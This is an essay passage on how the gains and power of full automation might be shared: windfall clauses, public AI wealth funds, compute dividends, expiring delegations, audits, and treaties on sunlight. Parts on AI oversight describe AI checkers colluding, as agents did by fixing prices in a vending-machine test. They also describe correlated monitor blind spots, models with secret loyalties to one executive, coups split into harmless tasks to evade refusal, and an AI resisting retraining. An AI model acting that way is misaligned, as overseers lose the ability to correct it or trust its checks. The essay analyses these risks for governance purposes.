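Binder thinks everyone could have the living standards of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation, and that the main obstacles would be political. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that leaders who understood how much everyone could gain might care more about managing the expansion well than about getting a slightly larger share of it.

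But owners might not share the output even if they would give up little by doing so. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, and most never have. Owners with rivals might refuse because in an arms race each side compares its power with the other's. They might also fear what other people would do with the energy, since someone with 4.6×10^16 watts could build many weapons. And sharing would require the greatest sacrifice from owners in the early years, when people would be writing the rules.

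Today people can demand a share because companies and governments need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appealed to that power when he urged billionaires to support higher taxes on AI wealth. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports his written warning that if they don't back a good version, they'll "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". That is a good reason to share while a mob can still threaten them, but it would carry little weight with owners guarded by their machines. The main test of any proposal is therefore whether it would still bind the people who control the machines once they no longer needed anyone else.

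### Promising to give away a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The amount owed would depend on a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of world output. The paper's illustrative rates work like income tax bands.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit within the band | Total owed at the top of the band |
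|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% of profits |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18% of profits |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 47% of profits |

In one example, a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, would have to donate $488 billion, about a tenth of its profit. Shared equally, that would come to only about $50 for each of the roughly 10 billion people likely to be alive by then.

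Companies might sign because the promise pleases their staff and governments and costs little while such profits look unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that the same companies would become less willing as the windfall came closer. No leading AI company has publicly signed such a clause. The closest thing was OpenAI's profit cap, which limited its first investors' returns to a hundred times what they had put in. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, before it had made a profit.

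O'Keefe and colleagues also considered how a company might try to avoid paying. It could move profits to a subsidiary, but the contract could cover the whole corporate group. It could pay the money out as dividends first, but American law requires a company to account for its debts before paying them. It could sell its AI to a company that hadn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit.

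Self-copying industry creates a bigger loophole. A company whose lunar factories only built more factories for its own use would sell nothing and so make no profit. It could grow to the scale of a star and owe nothing under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues mention basing the payments on the company's market value instead, which would close much of this loophole as long as its shares still traded.

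An American court would have to enforce the contract. If the company's machines did most of the country's policing, the court would have to rely on the company to carry out a ruling against itself.

### Public wealth funds

A public fund could own part of the industry instead of relying on donations. Alaska and Norway have run such funds for decades with money from oil.

Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to create the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. Since 1982 residents have received a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The constitution protects the fund's savings but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend to save money, and the next year the state's supreme court upheld the veto because the dividend formula was an ordinary law that the legislature didn't have to fund. The 2025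 dividend was less than a third of what the formula would have given.

Norway's fund holds about $2 trillion and pays no dividends to individuals. The government withdraws about 3% of it a year on average for public spending, under a guideline that most parties accept.

American politicians now want something similar for AI. Senator Bernie Sanders would require the largest AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a national fund, according to Financial Express's *50% tax on AI companies?* (2026). Cameron (2026) writes in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that the fund would hold about $7 trillion. It could pay annual dividends and would give the public some influence over how the companies are run, according to Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund*.

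OpenAI has reportedly offered much less, proposing to donate 1 to 5% of its own shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Mint's *U.S. Govt May Get 5% Stake In OpenAI* describes a possible fund, modelled on Alaska's, that other AI companies might join. The table assumes that both American funds would pay out 3% of their value a year, as Norway's does.

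| Fund | Source of the money | Yearly value per person |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Oil and mineral royalties | $1,000 in 2025 |
| Norway | The state's oil income | More than $10,000, through the government's budget |
| Sanders's proposal | Half of the largest AI companies' stock | About $600 |
| The same companies giving 5% each | Donated stock | About $60 |

The American figures are small because the companies are small compared with what they might become. If their value rose 500-fold, as energy use would by Type I, Sanders's fund could pay every American about $300,000 a year. The big advantage of owning shares over receiving a fixed sum is that the payments can grow with the companies. The other 96% of the world's people would get no such payments unless their governments owned shares too.

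Owning half a company wouldn't guarantee the fund half the votes. If SpaceX issued ordinary one-vote shares to the fund until it owned half the company, the fund would have only about a fifth of the votes, and Elon Musk would keep well over half. His board could then decide never to pay a dividend. A fund with voting control would avoid this problem but give whoever ran the government control of the machines. In *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, Stanford similarly complains that all the current plans would leave the shares with the government.

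Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government to own a stake in them as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their trouble making a profit. If so, they would be sharing ownership because they need the government, and might stop once they no longer need it.

Alaska and Norway also have power over oil companies that they wouldn't have over AI companies. Their governments control the right to drill, and the oil deposits can't be moved elsewhere. Nobody owns sunlight, so a company collecting it in space would need no such permission. A fund would have a much stronger basis if governments first agreed that collectors must pay for the sunlight they use.

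### Cheques and computing power

Musk has called for the federal government to pay a "universal HIGH INCOME" by cheque. According to Axios, he argues that robots would produce so much that the payments wouldn't cause inflation. He may be right about goods that robots can make, because supply would rise along with spending, but rents on well-placed land could still go up.

Musk hasn't said how large the cheques would be or who would fund them. If wages had disappeared, the government would have to tax the owners of the machines, including Musk, so the payments would depend on its ability to collect that tax.

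Sam Altman of OpenAI used to favour a basic income, but the writer Weeks reports that he said in 2026 that he no longer believed in it as much, because a fixed cash payment "does not get at what we're really going to need". He proposes instead giving everyone a share of the computing power that runs AI. People could use their share, sell it or donate it to causes such as cancer research, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. By the earlier estimate for Type I, an equal share could be worth the labour of 600 AI workers.

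Letting people sell their slices of computing power would be risky. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold theirs for very little, and a small number of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. Altman's plan could avoid this by letting people sell only the current year's computing power, and not their right to future years'.

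The chips would also still be in a company's data centre, and the company could switch them off. TechSpot raises a similar worry, that OpenAI might control the scheme. A person's slice would be safer if it ran on hardware that their city or country held, with its own power supply.

### Letting the whole world invest

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes relying on ordinary share ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI under government safety rules, and people, charities and governments worldwide could buy their shares. He suggests a limit of perhaps 20% for any single foreign country. He calls the model "basically the status quo", since much of it already exists.

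He thinks existing property law may be sturdier than a new institution governments design in a hurry. If powerful people in many countries owned shares, they would all lose if someone seized the company, and rival governments would have less reason to race against it.

Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything, and estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the figure would be 0.96, because everyone else would get nothing. Both arrangements leave most people with very little, but the nationalised project looks more equal if inequality is measured by how much the top 1% own. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's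 wealth, while no 1% of the world's population would own more than about 24% of the nationalised project.

Governments could spread the profits further through tax, but Bostrom also wants them to promise not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes on it. Those promises would reassure investors but make it harder for voters to claim a larger share later. A transfer on the scale Sanders proposes would presumably break the promises.

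Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries, so that the host countries could seize them as a last resort if a government broke its promises. He also mentions a lock that could disable important AI hardware if enough parties agreed. For example, nine governments might each hold a digital key, and any five could together shut the hardware down. If two keys were enough, two governments could blackmail everyone else, and if all nine were needed, one government could protect a tyrant by withholding its key.

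Unlike a dividend or a pledge, this lock wouldn't depend on the goodwill of the people who ran the machines, but it would work only while they needed hardware that contained it. Once a company could make its own chips on the Moon, it could leave the lock out, so the other keyholders would have to inspect the chip factories too.

### Powers that expire

Proposals for sharing income would still leave someone else in charge. To keep authority as well, people could delegate powers to AI for a fixed period. The powers would then lapse unless somebody renewed them, so nobody would have to step in to withdraw them, as they would with an ordinary delegation.

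Legislatures have long restrained armies by putting time limits on their legal authority or funding. From 1689, the English Parliament made army discipline lawful for only about a year at a time, so a king who wanted a working army had to keep summoning Parliament. The American constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at once. AI hardware could enforce a similar limit by stopping unless it regularly received a new permission signed by, say, a legislature.

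Renewal can become a formality, though. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have extended the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years. The energy ministry in the earlier example would have even less choice, because once it had closed its control room, refusing to renew the AI's permission would black out the country.

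A drill would make the expiry date more meaningful. Before each renewal, the ministry might have to run part of the grid for a day without the AI, or with a competitor's. If the ministry failed, it would have to restore its backup before delegating anything more. The drills would cost money, but they would reveal any loss of control while the ministry could still act.

The length of the term should also depend on how fast the economy grows. A five-year term is reasonable if output doubles every 30 years. If it doubled every year, the industry would be 32 times as large by the time anyone had to reconsider.

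### AI systems that check one another

Since people couldn't inspect trillions of decisions, they would need some AI systems to supervise others. One company's system might manage the power supply while another's looked for sabotage. A court could use a third to examine disputes between the two.

Adding more checkers helps a great deal if they make different mistakes. If each misses one dangerous plan in ten, and their errors are unrelated, three of them will all miss only one in a thousand. But if one dangerous plan in 20 uses a trick that none of them can recognise, perhaps because they learned from similar data, at least 5% of dangerous plans will get through however many checkers there are.

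AI systems that check each other might also cooperate against people's wishes, as the competing AI agents did when they fixed prices in the vending-machine test. Checking therefore works better if the systems have different developers and none gains by approving the others' work.

The army's AI and the AI that watches the army would need to answer to different people. If one president commanded both, the watching AI would not be an independent check. A parliament, a court and several regional governments could each control their own system, with enough machines or energy to resist an unlawful order from the others. This division of power could last after people were no longer needed as workers and soldiers, because machines would enforce it. It would fail if the leaders of these institutions colluded, and it might make armed conflict between them more dangerous.

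### Teaching AI to refuse

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude, a document that sets out how the company wants the model to think and behave, and which it uses in training. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is supposed to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that coups have always needed and that can refuse to take part. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

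If the training works, this would restore some of the protection against coups that is lost when machines replace soldiers. But a plotter could divide a coup into thousands of harmless-looking jobs, such as planning a delivery or testing a radio, so that no single copy of Claude saw the purpose. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainstream models, but not some models the company trains for specialised uses.

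Another of Anthropic's aims limits this protection. The company wants Claude to accept correction and not to resist retraining or shutdown, because its values might have turned out wrong. Claude can therefore decline to take part in a seizure of power, but someone who had captured Anthropic could train a new version that would take part. An AI that forcibly resisted retraining would prevent this, but then nobody could correct it if it was misaligned.

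People would have to protect the training process as well as write good instructions. Anthropic could require several independent keyholders to approve any change to a model that ran weapons or power stations. Outside inspectors could confirm that the model in use was the one they had tested.

### Auditors and the White House accord

Six companies took a step towards outside inspection on 29 September 2026. Donald Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term Trump now uses for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of protection:

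- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and in use
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" eventually, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

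Without a common auditor, a company that chooses and pays its own can look for a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later collapsed. A government could reduce this problem by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a fee on the whole industry.

Even a strict auditor might not look for a model that secretly obeyed one chief executive. The dangers named in the accord are hacking and biological and chemical threats. The accord is also meant to show that the technology "is operating as intended", but such a model would be operating as that executive intended. The board committee might not object either, since Musk chooses most of the directors at SpaceX, which owns xAI.

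An audit only provides information, and someone else has to be able to act on it. The accord leaves that to the companies. It doesn't legally bind them now, and it wouldn't hold them if they no longer needed anyone. Its main value may be in training inspectors, who could learn the work while companies still want public approval and later do it under a law with penalties.

### Waiting before anyone takes the Sun

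Current space treaties have no specific rules about sunlight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a clear rule would help even without a world police force, because other countries would be more likely to stop an exclusive grab for resources while they still could if it plainly broke international law. The paper recommends making such agreements early, so that cooperating looks better to everyone than gambling on winning a race.

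The simplest agreement would be to ban large claims for, say, 50 years while governments worked out who should get what. Governments did something like this in Antarctica. In 1959, twelve countries, seven of which had claimed territory there, agreed to leave those claims unsettled, and a 1991 protocol forbids mining. The arrangement has lasted, but nobody yet has much to gain from breaking it.

Humanity as a whole would lose almost nothing by waiting. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so leaving its light unused for a century would waste roughly one part in 50 million of what remains. A country with the fastest-growing machines would have more to lose, because the delay would give its rivals time to catch up.

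A ban could still let people collect up to a billionth of the Sun's output, which would be enough for 38 Type I civilisations. A swarm that breached this limit would need 30 more doublings to surround the Sun, and others could detect its growing waste heat. If each doubling took a year, the swarm would need 30 years to finish, but others would have to act near the beginning, while it was still small enough to destroy.

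### Dividing sunlight in advance

Governments could also agree on shares before anyone knew who would be ahead. Each would give up its chance of getting everything in return for a guaranteed share. The bargain would appeal to anyone who cared mainly about becoming richer, because one per cent of the Sun's output is more than 37 doublings above humanity's present energy use, and the other 99% would add fewer than seven. The bargain would appeal less to a government that wanted to dominate.

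Governments sharing the output would have to agree on whom to count. If all 193 members of the United Nations got equal shares, each resident of Tuvalu would receive more than 100,000 times as much as each resident of India. Equal shares per person would be fairer, but would reward countries for increasing their populations and, if AI systems could count as people, for making copies of those systems. Governments could avoid this by using the population on a fixed date, but then they would need another rule for people born afterwards.

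An agreement to divide resources also has to include everyone strong enough to ignore it. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands outside Europe between themselves. The English, French and Dutch were not party to the treaty and built their own empires in the regions it covered.

Shares would be more secure if people owned the collectors themselves. If the leading power decided to stop sharing, a country with its own collectors could keep using the light they gathered, while one that relied on monthly payments would have to ask for them to resume. Weaker countries might need help to build and defend collectors before the space for them ran out.

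### Licences for orbits

An international authority could instead license each project. Under the law of the sea, a company that wants to mine the deep seabed has to propose an area big enough for two operations of similar value. The International Seabed Authority then decides which half to keep for developing countries. Since the company doesn't know which half it will get, it has no reason to offer a bad one. An authority for sunlight could ask for two equally good sets of orbits, grant licences that expired after a few doublings, and charge a yearly fee that it shared among everyone on Earth.

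If the fee were 1% of the power operators collected, and together they captured 1% of the Sun's output, each person would receive about 4.6×10^12 watts, nearly a quarter of the power the whole world uses today.

The seabed system also shows how such an authority can fail. The United States never joined the law of the sea treaty, and in April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters. An orbital authority could refuse a licence, but it would need governments to punish an operator that went ahead anyway. Governments could at first deny the operator launches, chips or radio frequencies, but once it no longer needed these, they could stop it only by force.

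### Building promises into the machines

Most of these proposals depend on courts, governments or customers whose power might disappear. One reply is that people could make their promises now, while they still need one another, and build those promises into the machines that will later hold the power.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of two countries that restrict their automated armies so that the machines obey a treaty between them. Each side could verify the restriction on the other's army, or both could trust a separate system, which the paper calls a "treaty bot", to enforce the deal. The same approach could make every self-copying factory reserve a tenth of its output for the public and pass that rule on to any factory it built.

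Accidental errors probably wouldn't destroy such a rule. Suppose one factory in a million lacked it and kept all its output, so that it and its descendants doubled ten times for every nine doublings of the rest. After the 44 doublings to the Sun's full output, factories without the rule would make up only about 0.002% of the industry. Deliberate removal is much more dangerous. If someone who owned a tenth of the factories removed the rule from them, they would own about 70% of the industry by then. To prevent this, the other machines would have to detect the removal early and be willing to stop it.

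To trust the arrangement, each side would need to know that the other's machines ran the software it had inspected, with no hidden instructions. Nobody can yet examine an advanced AI model and rule out a secret loyalty. Governments would also have to put the arrangement in place before any of them got far enough ahead to refuse it. If they did both, the promise could hold even after people lost their bargaining power, because the leaders' own machines would not carry out orders to break it.

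That strength also makes such agreements hard to change, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that they could last indefinitely even if both parties came to regret them. The American constitution contains a mild example. To win over the smaller states, its drafters gave every state two senators and specified that no state could lose its equal vote without its own consent. In 1790 the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest. California now has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming, but Californians can't change the arrangement unless states like Wyoming agree.

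Rules for using a star's energy could go out of date much faster. Reserving all sunlight for human beings would be a serious injustice if some AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, but giving AI systems a generous share could be a disaster if they turned out to have none. An amendment procedure would let people correct such mistakes, but anyone who wanted to take over could try to capture that procedure.

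One compromise would be to make only a few simple promises permanent and leave everything else open to change. The machines might guarantee each living person 100 kilowatts and a habitable Earth, and refuse any order to break that guarantee. Three-quarters of the keyholders might be able to change the other rules, after a delay long enough for people to object. The owners of a star would give up almost none of its energy to meet the guarantee. People would be comfortable, but their share of the energy would be too small to give them much influence over what the machines did elsewhere.
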